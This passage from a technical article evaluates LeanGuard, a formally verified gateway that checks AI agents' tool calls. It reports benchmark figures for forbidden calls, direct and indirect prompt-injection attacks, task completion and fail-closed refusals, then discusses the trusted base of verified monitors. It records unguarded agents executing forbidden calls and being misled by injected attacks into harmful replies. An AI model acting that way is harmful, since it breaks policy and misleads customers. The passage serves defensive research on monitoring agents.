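The tests used five Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. When feedback is enabled, LeanGuard tells the agent which rule a refused call broke and suggests what to do.

| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, forbidden calls executed | At least 33 | 0 |
| τ²-bench, tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap, successful direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% |
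| DTap, successful indirect attacks | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap, ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The zero follows from the design, because LeanGuard runs only the calls it has accepted. The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 unguarded runs. The true count may be higher, because Sankar and colleagues couldn't check afterwards whether the customer had consented.

The overall fall in completed τ²-bench tasks isn't statistically significant, but results differed by domain. Completion fell by 7.9 percentage points in retail and rose by about 2.5 points in both airline and telecom. When Sankar and colleagues ran one model four times on a separate set of tasks, its retail score fell from 86.9 to 75.0 per cent. One retail rule is stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls in the main test, which may explain part of the fall. Without feedback, overall completion was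 68.9 per cent, a significant fall.

An LLM judge still found policy violations in 6.5 per cent of the guarded runs, compared with 9.7 per cent of the unguarded ones. Some of the judge's findings were mistakes, but others concerned rules that nobody had translated into Lean, such as when to transfer a customer to a human. In a few cases, the record of the customer's consent was wrong. A separate LLM simulated the confirmation screen, and one approval it produced didn't keep the customer's payment limit. LeanGuard's theorem doesn't cover untranslated rules or incorrect consent records.

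The large fall in ordinary DTap tasks comes mainly from the permissions that the agents had. The deployment was read-only, so an agent could look up records but had no authority to book a trip, place a trade or send an email. Sankar and colleagues examined the 1,918 ordinary cases that an agent solved without the guard and failed with it:

| LeanGuard's first intervention | Cases |
|---|---|
| It refused to register a patient | 992 |
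| It refused another write that the agent had no authority to make | 810 |
| It failed closed, for example because it couldn't determine a call's effect | 103 |
| It didn't intervene | 13 |

The drop therefore shows that agents can't complete tasks that require writing when they don't have write permission. It provides little evidence about how much temporal rules or verified decisions hinder agents, and it doesn't show how many tasks the agents would complete with suitable permissions.

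The same restriction makes the protection look better than it would be in ordinary use, because an attacker can't trick an agent into placing a trade if it isn't allowed to place any. Telecom is the most informative domain, since its ordinary tasks rarely require writing. Task completion was 75.1 per cent without LeanGuard and 75.3 per cent with it, while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. This shows that the guard can stop attacks without disrupting work that only requires reading. An operator whose agent has to make payments would still need a test that allows legitimate ones.

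Failing closed could be a bigger problem for other kinds of agent. LeanGuard stopped 5,792 DTap calls because it couldn't determine their effects, and almost half were general shell commands, which coding agents use often.

In the 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, it accepted no tool calls that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false diagnosis or a request for passport details, and a check on tool calls can't prevent such replies.

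LeanGuard can also search for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable, and prove that the changed call satisfies the policy. On recorded τ²-bench runs, it found such a repair for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by an argument, usually within a few milliseconds. Most repairs changed the destination of a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these repairs, so the test doesn't show whether they would help. Payment B lacked an approval, so no change to its arguments could repair it.

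The same replay reproduced all 7,720 of LeanGuard's live decisions, and Lean checked each of the 1,613 refusals as a separate theorem. An operator can therefore use a verified gateway during the run and produce a proof of a refusal that someone later disputes.

### The trusted base

The trusted base of a verdict is the set of components that must work correctly for a proved guarantee to hold in practice. Verification reduces the trusted base but doesn't eliminate it.

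| System | What the proof covers | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| VeriMon | The monitoring algorithm | The programs that read the formula and the log, about 130 lines of connecting code, Isabelle, and the OCaml compiler |
| WhyMon | The certificate checker | The formula and log that the checker receives, Isabelle, and the OCaml compiler |
| LeanGuard | The decision to accept or refuse a call | The software that reports the state of accounts and orders, the consent records, the interception of every call, and Lean |

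An error in a small component can still invalidate a verdict. If the program that reads VeriMon's formulas turned "24 hours" into "24 minutes", VeriMon would correctly evaluate the wrong rule and report payment A as a violation.

The auditor has to establish six things before a verdict on R1 counts as audit evidence. "Provable once" means that one proof is needed for each version of the rules or the monitor.

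| What the auditor must establish | Status | How this applies to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| The formula matches the policy | Assumed | People review the formula and test traces, and confirm that an approval must match the payment and the amount |
| The rules are consistent | Provable once | A solver searches for conflicts between R1 and the other rules; for some languages, it can search only up to a size limit |
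| The monitor is correct | Provable once | The operator uses a verified monitor; with certificates, the auditor can instead check each run |
| The record is complete | Assumed | No approval of payment B is missing from the log; numbered events reveal some gaps, but not an approval by telephone |
| Grounding is right | Checkable per run | People compare the events labelled `pay` and `approve` with the original calls and responses |
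| Every action passes the monitor | Assumed | The agent has no other way to pay; the bank's records can reveal payments that bypassed the gateway |
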